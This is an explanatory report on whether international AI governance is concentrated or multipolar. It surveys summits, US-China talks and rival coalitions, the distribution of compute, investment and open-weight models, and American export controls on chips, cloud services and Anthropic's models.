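# Multipolar versus Concentrated Governance of AI among Major Regional Powers

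## What multipolar and concentrated governance of AI mean

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, agreements and institutions that shape how people build, release and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is national, such as an act of parliament or a licence from a ministry. International AI governance is the part that governments agree on together or impose on one another, and it is recent. Before 2023 it consisted largely of statements of principle, such as those that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019 and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, adopted in 2021. Since 2023 governments have held summits, signed declarations and quarrelled over the sale of computer chips, but they have not settled which of them should write the rules.

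AI governance is concentrated when one, two or a few powers make the rules that others live with, and multipolar when several poles share in making and enforcing them. A pole is a state or bloc that can change the outcome of a negotiation by acting or by refusing to act. A government that attends, speaks and signs the final text is not a pole if the text would have been the same without it, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how multipolar an arrangement is.

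### What the rules are about

Most AI diplomacy concerns the safety of the most capable models, trade in chips and models, technical standards, and military use.

Safety talks mostly concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Laws need a more precise definition, but *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that none has been agreed. Some definitions use capability, as in the safety commitments adopted at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, which cover general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Other definitions use compute, the computing power needed to train and run a model, and cover any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Compute thresholds are easy to check but become outdated as training methods improve. Capability tests avoid this problem, but someone has to run them and judge the results. *Frontier AI Safety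 and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier models by capability and lets the boundary shift with the tools and permissions a model has. The choice of definition determines which developers, and therefore which countries, a rule covers.

Trade rules work mainly through export controls, which require a government licence before a good, technology or service may go to foreigners. These controls are most effective at a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that few suppliers control and that is hard to replace. But they cannot recall an open-weight model once its developer has published it, because anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers set during training) and run them. Governments that fear depending on a foreign licensing office talk of sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity that a state can keep using without another state's permission.

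Standards set out, for example, how to test a model or report an incident. They spread across borders through mutual recognition, in which one jurisdiction agrees to accept another's tests or certificates as its own. This spares companies from repeating the same test in each jurisdiction, and it gives influence to the government that wrote the test. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) lists standards as one of six forms of AI governance, a scheme it adopts from earlier work. The other five are ethical codes, industry self-governance, contracts and licences, international agreements, and domestic laws that reach beyond national borders. Only international agreements are made between states, so much of what governs AI across borders is not a treaty.

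Military AI has its own forums. Natorski notes that diplomats discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, while a separate series of summits, REAIM, deals with responsible military AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* acknowledges the military risks but excludes them from its scope. Military and civilian AI are harder to separate in practice, because armies buy from the same companies as everyone else. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered an end to contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the US government uses their products.

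Many governments would rank a fifth subject, access to AI and its benefits, above the others. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) lists sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries among the four functions of global AI governance, along with scientific assessment, common norms and standards, and collective security. The consultations before a UN meeting in July 2026 drew more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

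### Why national rules are not enough

Klein and Patrick expect much of the regulation to be domestic. They still think international rules are necessary because a handful of countries develop the advanced systems and chips, but people elsewhere can access many of the models. A state can ban a practice on its own soil and still suffer its consequences from abroad. If the government where the developer is based is unable or unwilling to act, the affected state needs some backstop. Nine governments gave a similar reason in November 2026 in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl. They wrote that frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact, and that no single state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks.

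Competition adds a second difficulty. Even if two governments would both prefer strict testing everywhere, each may hesitate to impose it alone for fear that its own developers will fall behind while they wait for results. A shared rule removes that fear only if each side can check that the other complies, which is why negotiators care so much about verification. Rivalry makes common rules useful but also hard to establish, and Klein and Patrick warn that major powers and leading companies have strong incentives to resist them.

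How far national rules fall short depends partly on the size of the country's market. A government with a large market can set conditions for selling into it, and foreign companies will often meet them rather than leave. Sierra Leone, which also signed the Paris Declaration, has a small market and cannot count on companies to comply.

### Holding the technology and writing the rules

Complaints about concentration in AI often conflate how few states or firms can build advanced AI with how few decide the rules for it. In the TIME article *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) complains that the world outside the United States and China has little say in how AI is "built, tested, and governed". That may well be true of all three, but concentration in building AI calls for different evidence and remedies than concentration in governing it.

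Greater AI capability does not always come with stricter governance. The United States has by far the most capability, with roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, against 15% for China, according to a UN scientific panel cited by Tanner and colleagues. Yet the scheme the US government set up in June 2026 to see frontier models before release is voluntary and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The EU has far less capability but has a binding AI Act with fines. Other fields have clearer examples of each combination.

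| | Few make the rules | Many make the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Few hold the capability** | Nuclear arms limits: Washington and Moscow held most of the warheads and negotiated the limits between themselves. The US–China AI dialogue of 2026 has the same two-party form. | Large airliners: Boeing and Airbus build most of them, while 193 states belong to the UN aviation body that sets international safety standards. |
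| **Many hold the capability** | Bank capital: every country has banks, but central bankers from about a dozen rich countries wrote the 1988 Basel rules, which more than 100 countries adopted. | Climate: nearly every state emits greenhouse gases, and UN treaties, development banks and networks of cities each govern a part of the problem. |

The airliner case shows that governance of a technology need not be concentrated just because only a few can build it. Concluding that it will be concentrated requires a further premise, for instance that the states hosting the builders would ignore any rule they had not written. That premise may hold for AI, but it needs its own argument. The Basel case shows that spreading a technology does not necessarily spread the power to make rules for it.

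Capability also has several parts, which may be concentrated to different degrees. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, describes frontier models as apparently concentrated in a few mostly American firms, and the rest of the technology stack as more fragmented. It also distinguishes state control over AI from the power of private firms. In these terms, China combines strong state control with firms that are in effect subordinate to the state, so the number of firms matters less there. In the United States, firms are closer to being independent actors. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, even describes private labs as increasingly rivalling nation-states in power and reach. When somebody calls AI "concentrated", it therefore helps to ask who holds it and at which layer of the stack.

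### From one power to every state

Arrangements for making rules can be set on a scale by how many states have a hand in them.

Governance by one power is the most concentrated form. For example, the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers whether or not Beijing consents. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the chip dispute was still open when the two leaders met on 19 November 2026, for the third time that year.

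The next form is governance by two powers, which so far consists only of talks and a communication channel, with no rule that binds either side. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for the technology, while *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, used "artificial intelligence". More importantly, nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. By November, the plans also included sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

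A minilateral agreement is limited to a few chosen governments. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. A smaller pact followed in November, when the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to a Financial Times story relayed in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*. Such groups can grow large and still be concentrated if one member sets the terms and decides who joins.

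The same doubt applies to the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed in 2025. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, ten African states and twelve Asian ones. Its membership is wider than Pax Silica's. But it is more multipolar only if its other members can outvote or obstruct China, and it is too new to tell whether they can.

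The next arrangement along the scale is the regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body in charge. Klein and Patrick expect AI to end up with one. Their model is climate, which is governed by a UN framework convention, a scientific panel, several funds, the G20 and alliances of banks. A regime complex doesn't fit neatly on the scale because it can contain every other arrangement on it, including bilateral deals. It belongs towards the wide end because a state shut out of one institution may have influence in another.

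A universal body admits every state. The closest example for AI is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all 193 member states met in Geneva in July 2026. It makes no binding rules, and its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. A universal body with binding powers has only been proposed. In 2023, three founders of OpenAI suggested an agency for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea. Less than a year later, Klein and Patrick judged that the search for a single institution had faded.

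"Multilateral" is easily confused with "multipolar", which concerns who has weight within a form of cooperation. By the classic definition that Natorski uses, "multilateral" covers any coordination among three or more states under general principles, however influence is divided among them. Pax Silica and the UN could both qualify.

### Which states to count

The United States, Europe, Japan and India make a natural list for anyone interested in how democracies might share the work. Three of the four are middle powers, states or blocs with substantial AI capacity but well below that of the United States and China; Britain and Canada are others. (CERRE uses the term more narrowly and treats the EU separately.)

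The list does not adequately describe the balance without China. China has the second-largest share of large-scale computing power, and it has imposed binding rules on its own AI companies since before the EU's act became law. It is one of the two leading powers, takes part in their only standing AI dialogue, and founded a rival organisation. It also influences agreements that exclude it, such as the nine-government accord of November 2026, which is about Chinese risks. China passes the test for a pole because a limit on frontier models that it refused would not be worldwide.

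Whether Europe counts as one pole depends on the negotiation, because the EU sometimes acts as one and its twenty-seven members sometimes act separately. In market regulation, a single AI Act applies across the EU, so a developer that wants European customers deals with one body of law. But the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state alone, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Member states can therefore sign security agreements that the EU does not, as France, Finland and the Netherlands did with the Paris Declaration. Pax Silica admitted the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands as four separate partners.

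The United States has a milder form of the same problem. California and New York have passed AI laws closer to the Biden administration's approach than to current federal policy, and CERRE considers that conflict unresolved. However, the federal government still represents all fifty states abroad.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- **October–November 2023:** G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct; AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park
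- **March–May 2024:** European Parliament vote on the AI Act; AI Seoul Summit
- **February 2025:** AI Action Summit, Paris
- **December 2025:** Pax Silica declaration
- **February 2026:** AI Impact Summit, New Delhi
- **July 2026:** UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva; World AI Cooperation Organisation agreement
- **September 2026:** US–China agreement on an AI dialogue
- **November–December 2026:** Paris Declaration; Trump–Xi meeting, Shenzhen; G20 summit, Miami (due in December)

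## How AI capacity and digital economies are distributed

A state with its own computing power, money, skilled people and customers can hold out more easily in a negotiation over AI. The United States leads on most measures of AI capacity, but the size of its lead varies considerably between measures.

### Computing power by location and by owner

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that about 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself. Epoch can work from customs records because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) describes this method in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* and reports that the American share of new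 capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

The rest of the world, including the EU, Japan, India and the Gulf states, shares the remaining 18%, which Epoch's headline figures do not break down. Older sources cover some of them. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter that draws on Epoch and Federal Reserve data, puts the EU below 5%. In a May 2025 survey of large computing clusters, Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares. Neither source gives a separate figure for India.

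That survey and the UN panel both put China's share at 15%. The survey covered publicly reported clusters, whereas the customs method tracks chips as they arrive, so the later figure of 10% is not evidence that China's share fell.

China's share also depends on the unit of measurement. It has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their combined performance, which 何 attributes to its reliance on weaker chips and to export controls. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of regional shares, puts China's share at 11%, based on the power the chips draw. Smuggling adds more uncertainty than the choice of unit. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (chips counted as multiples of Nvidia's H100) were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese compute.

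The American share of AI compute is even larger by ownership than by location. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures exclude smaller American owners. Some of this compute is abroad, so a Microsoft data centre in Hyderabad counts towards India's share by location and America's by ownership. The Indian government controls the land and the power supply, but Microsoft is also subject to American law.

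*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) applies the same distinction to the whole supply chain, which it divides into 137 elements. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnam has one position through its firms and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither link is enough to establish government control. Neither link identifies who uses the chips either, since most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on (Epoch AI, *Data on AI Chip Owners*). The ownership data in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers the largest American cloud companies but treats Chinese customers as a group, so it cannot show how concentrated ownership is within China.

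The number of data centres in a country is a poor measure of its AI capacity, because one site can have more capacity than dozens of others. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is among China's largest, yet it has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief*. Lists of the largest sites are also a poor measure, because they leave out most of the world's capacity. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counts three Chinese sites among the top sixty, but the whole list, including sites still under construction, amounts to only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute.

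### Who makes the chips

China is a major chip exporter, but most of the chips it exports are not the processors that train frontier models. Official trade statistics put its chip exports at $177 billion in the first half of 2026, up 96% on a year earlier, as James (2026) reports in *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion*. The average exported chip was worth about a dollar, and a surge in memory prices inflated the total. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of processors for frontier models, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

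American companies design most AI chips, and Nvidia's alone account for over 60% of total compute. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, Stanford HAI reports. The EU, Japan and India therefore make almost none, although European and Japanese suppliers provide machines and materials that the factories need. A comparison limited to the five large powers leaves out Taiwan, on which all of them depend, though not equally. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

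### Investment, models and researchers

The gap is widest in private investment. American AI companies attracted $285.9 billion in 2025 and Chinese ones $12.4 billion, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to AI Index figures reported by The Next Web (2026). Companies in California received $218 billion of the American total. India and Japan each attracted roughly $1 billion in 2024, according to the previous edition of the AI Index.

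The ratio overstates the American lead in resources. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* points out that Chinese state guidance funds, public money steered towards favoured industries, complicate the comparison. The measure also excludes what large firms in both countries spend from their own revenue. Public spending is also hard to compare. Stanford HAI puts it at $20.4 billion for the United States and about $3.7 billion for Europe between 2013 and 2024. However, the American total includes grants, while the European total covers contracts and includes $1.6 billion from Britain, which is outside the EU.

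The United States and China are closer in their number of notable models. Epoch AI compiles the list, using criteria such as technical advance, citations and wide use. American organisations produced 50 in 2025 and Chinese ones 30, twice as many as the year before. Data Party THU, in *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, gives China 31, South Korea five, and Canada, France and Britain one each. Japan and India do not appear. These counts do not show how far a model exceeded the threshold for inclusion. When Poleg weights the models by the computing power used to train them, the United States and China account for nearly all of the total.

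Assigning a model to a country also requires judgement. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses the location of the authors' main organisation, whereas Poleg splits a model equally among the countries associated with it.

The best American model scored 2.7% higher than the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). The figure comes from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena's scores have no natural zero, so the percentage does not measure the difference in ability. It is safer to conclude that ordinary users had trouble telling the two apart. The models might still differ a great deal on a week-long programming job.

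Researchers are the hardest input to count. Stanford HAI finds that the United States has by far the most AI researchers and developers. A narrower count of top researchers, which MUFG takes from The Economist, shows China and the United States well ahead of everyone else. This count is based on where people work, so an Indian graduate at a laboratory in California adds to the American total. That is reasonable for measuring present capacity but hides how much the American lead depends on immigration. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, including 80% in the last year.

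### Who uses AI

GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) notes that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, while two countries largely control the infrastructure behind it. It is less clear how intensively each country uses AI, because the surveys measure different things. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025. Japan's communications ministry surveyed individuals for its 2025 white paper and found that 81% of respondents in China had used generative AI, compared with 69% in the United States, 59% in Germany and 27% in Japan. The ministry's survey did not cover India.

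Respondents in all four countries answered the same question in the Japanese survey, so it is some evidence that Japan lags in personal use. However, online panels tend to miss older and rural people, and China has many of both. The survey's 59% for Germans is not comparable with Eurostat's 20% for firms, because trying a chatbot once is different from using AI in a business.

### Digital economies

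Official estimates of the digital economy's size differ even more in what they cover. The ones below come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, two Chinese state bodies, Eurostat, Japan's communications ministry and India's IT ministry. They are for the early 2020s, before most of the AI investment boom.

| | What the estimate covers | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Digital infrastructure, e-commerce and paid digital services | 10% (2022) |
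| **China, broad** | Digital industries plus the output that digital tools add in other industries | 42.8% (2023) |
| **China, narrow** | Core digital industries only | 9.9% (2023) |
| **EU** | Makers of information technology and providers of related services | about 5% |
| **Japan** | Information and communications, including broadcasting and media content | about 10% |
| **India** | Information technology, online platforms and the digital part of banking, retail and education | 11.7% (2022–23) |

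The table cannot be used to rank countries' digital economies because the estimates use different definitions. At 2023 exchange rates, the broad estimate for China is roughly $7.6 trillion, nearly three times the American figure of $2.6 trillion, while the narrow estimate is about $1.8 trillion, well below the American figure. India's higher percentage does not mean that its economy is more digital than Japan's, because the Indian estimate includes parts of banking and shopping that the Japanese one leaves out.

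In about 2024, China had roughly 1.1 billion internet users, India 900 million, the EU 420 million, the United States 320 million and Japan 110 million. India's figure is the least certain because some sources count people and others count subscriptions. These users are an asset in bargaining, but they don't all bring in the same revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as the American firms OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

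American companies provide most of the cloud computing (computing power that firms rent over the internet) used outside China. Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took more than 60% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, and that European providers hold about 15% of their home market. Chinese customers mainly use Chinese providers such as Alibaba and Huawei, so China has far more control over its domestic cloud than Europe does, despite having less advanced chips.

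Countries rank differently again in digital trade. The World Trade Organization put India's exports of digitally delivered services, such as software and remote office work, at $257 billion in 2023, ahead of China's $207 billion. The United States is the largest single exporter. Japan paid over 6 trillion yen more for digital services in 2024 than it earned from them, much of it to American companies. Europe's figures are harder to interpret because when a California company sells advertising across the continent from its Dublin office, trade statistics record an Irish export.

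### How many powers the figures amount to

Economists and political scientists have a simple way to turn a set of shares into a number of players. They square each share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total:

**N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)**

N is the effective number of powers. If four powers hold a quarter each, the squared shares add up to 0.25 and N is 4. If one power holds everything, N is 1. Squaring gives large shares more weight, so even a large number of small holders barely changes N.

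If four powers have shares of 75%, 15%, 5% and 5%, the squares of those shares are 0.5625, 0.0225, 0.0025 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.59. Dividing 1 by 0.59 gives about 1.7, so the distribution is as concentrated as if there were fewer than two equal powers. These shares nearly match MUFG's estimates of compute for the United States, China, the EU and everyone else.

In Epoch's newer location figures, the United States has 72% and China 10%, and the split of the other 18% is unpublished. N would be 1.8 if one power held all of that 18%, and 1.9 if hundreds of tiny holders shared it. No division of the remainder could bring N to two, because the American share alone contributes 0.52 to the sum. N can reach two only if the leader's share falls below about 71%.

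Computing capacity used to be much more evenly distributed. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) has a computing capacity series that starts in January 2020, with China at 7.38 units, the United States at 7.26, the EU at 0.65 and the rest of the world at 3.00. Those figures give an N of about 2.9, with China slightly ahead. Early coverage was thin, so the decimal is unreliable, but compute clearly became concentrated within about five years, during the boom in large models.

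Other inputs give other answers:

| Input | Parties compared | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | United States and China only | 1.1 |
| AI compute by location, since 2022 | World | 1.8–1.9 |
| Notable models, 2025 | All countries listed | 2.3 |
| AI compute by location, January 2020 | United States, China, EU, rest of world | 2.9 |
| Internet users, about 2024 | United States, China, EU, Japan, India | 3.5 |

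The rows cover different sets of parties, so small differences between them are not meaningful. But the gap between compute and users is large, and it corresponds to a disagreement about what decides who governs AI. People who think it is control of frontier training will count one and a half to two powers, while those who think it is access to customers will count three or four, with India among the largest.

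The formula's assumption that power is proportional to share is a bigger problem than the choice of rows, because a small share of the right thing can make a state a pole. Taiwan has a very small share of compute by location, yet nobody could build the data centres without its factories. The effective number is useful for checking a claim that some input is concentrated, but it can't be used to determine how many states have a veto.

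### How far open-weight models trail

Few organisations can train a frontier model, but many can run one if its developer publishes the weights. The concentration of training therefore matters less to everyone else when the published models are good.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) gives the newest general estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

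These lags grow by a day every day until somebody publishes a better model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, so the gap did not narrow steadily across these releases. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

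On Epoch AI's own index of general capability, open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that the leading open-weight model on cybersecurity tasks, the Chinese GLM-5.3, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

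The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the choice of test. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index when it appeared in October, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. That would make the gap very small. But *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or because the questions have leaked into the training data. Someone choosing a model for work that no benchmark covers should probably expect the longer lag.

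Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete. Its September edition puts open models about 4.4 months behind. Task length is doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the gap would close if these rates continued. However, Mozilla also notes that the gap resets with every release cycle, and Mozilla has an interest in open models doing well.

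### The dispute over distillation

The leading open-weight models are Chinese, although China hosts only about a tenth of the world's compute. American officials say Chinese developers stay close to their American rivals through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

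Hardly anyone disputes that distillation happens, but there is disagreement over how much it has narrowed the gap. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quoted an unnamed US official who said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as standard practice in talks in July.

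The public figures fit both accounts. A developer that learned mainly by distillation would always release its models some weeks after its teacher, as Kimi did, but so would one that worked a little more slowly. Chinese models are about three months ahead of the best American open-weight ones, which is weak evidence of copying because American laboratories mostly keep their strongest models closed, so Amazon's Ergo is a poor guide to what they can do. A markedly longer lag on secret tests than on public ones would be better evidence, because a copied model may reproduce its teacher's answers to familiar questions without its wider ability. However, tuning to public benchmarks would produce the same pattern.

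Better training data can also help make up for limited compute. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because its developers carefully selected and cleaned its training data. Smuggled chips may also account for a third of China's compute. Given these alternatives, officials have not published enough evidence to support the claim that distillation is the main cause.

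If Chinese developers depend heavily on the outputs of American models, American companies could widen the gap by detecting and blocking the accounts that collect those outputs. Blocking would have little effect if the developers depend mostly on their own research. Countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models therefore have a stake in the dispute, though neither side has consulted them.

### What the gap leaves to everyone else

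Suppose a health ministry wants a model to summarise patient records, but its country has no frontier developer. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four months, the ministry can wait four months and then run a suitable model on its own machines for as long as it likes. If they trailed by five years, it would have to rent a model from one of a few companies on their terms, or go without. It would then be in a much weaker position, open to pressure through control of chips and models, even if the number of frontier developers were the same.

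A short lag between open and closed models helps most with tasks whose difficulty stays the same, such as summarising patient records. Mozilla finds that either kind of model will do for jobs that take a person under eight hours. A short lag helps less where the ministry faces an opponent. A hospital that defends its network with an open-weight model may be half a year behind an attacker with access to the best closed one, and may still be that far behind next year. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, makes the related point that in business the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones in "perpetual catch-up".

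The ministry also needs chips to run the model. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights allowed organisations with spare capacity to host the model themselves. A country with little capacity gains less from this and may rent an open-weight model from an American cloud company, which would restore some of the dependence it hoped to avoid.

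Governments have even fewer options when they distrust one of the suppliers. By Raschka's measure, a ministry that rules out Chinese models must accept a lag of about six months instead of three. It also cannot easily build a successor from what developers publish. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Others can run and adapt these models but cannot recreate them, so if Moonshot and Amazon stopped publishing, the ministry's fallback models would immediately start to become outdated.

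Some middle powers hope to build a strategy on a short gap between frontier models and the alternatives. A short gap gives them a tolerable second option, which makes them harder to threaten with a cut-off. They still have no say in how the next frontier model is trained or tested, because its developer does not need their consent.

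## American control over access to models and chips

The value of a fallback model to a middle power depends on whether anyone would cut off the country's access to the best models. In June 2026 the US government cut off every other country at once by barring foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. It relied on export law, which gives it firm control over chips, some control over cloud services and disputed control over models.

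### Chips, cloud services and models

Chips fit easily into export law because they are physical objects that cross a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, can require a licence to export them. The Biden administration wanted to require these licences worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped chip exports by country and added model weights to the control list. The rule was never enforced, and the Trump administration announced its repeal in May 2025 and completed it in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

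The same document added narrower controls, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that chips will be passed on to forbidden buyers. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries, and BIS says it will consider import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need.

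Renting out computing power is harder to control because the chips stay where they are. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would bring remote access under those regulations. The November rule restricts cloud services by controlling the chips they use. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later must also apply, and one that already had them has 90 days to apply.

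Models raise a different problem from chips. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes control of a model's weights from control of its outputs and control of access to the running model. Export law fits the weights best, because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would not affect most customers, who never receive the weights and instead send prompts to the developer's servers and get answers back.

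| | What Washington can restrict | What a foreign user keeps after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Sale and transfer of the hardware | Chips already installed |
| **Cloud computing** | Supply of chips to data centres with forbidden customers | Whatever work it can move to another provider |
| **Hosted models** | Use of the model, if the June 2026 order was lawful | Saved answers, but not the model |
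| **Published weights** | Future releases only | A working copy |

Cutting off access to hosted models is the quickest restriction to take effect. A company that rents a model can lose it the same day, while a country that can no longer buy chips falls behind over months or years.

### How a letter can withdraw a model

The US Commerce Department stopped foreign use of Anthropic's models with an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it give Commerce this power. Commerce does not have to publish a draft or invite comments, and the requirement applies immediately.

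The letter rested on two provisions, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One is a regulation on exports that could serve military intelligence in specified countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used its power over emerging technology before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, carried by the Miami Herald, 2026).

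*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before making the models available to any destination or "foreign person" anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" doctrine, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as an export to that person's home country. The doctrine does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents. A French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco therefore lost access, even if she worked for Anthropic. The letter restricted destinations as well as people, so a US citizen in Paris also lost access.

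Anthropic shut off its American customers, though Lutnick had not ordered it to, because his order applied immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

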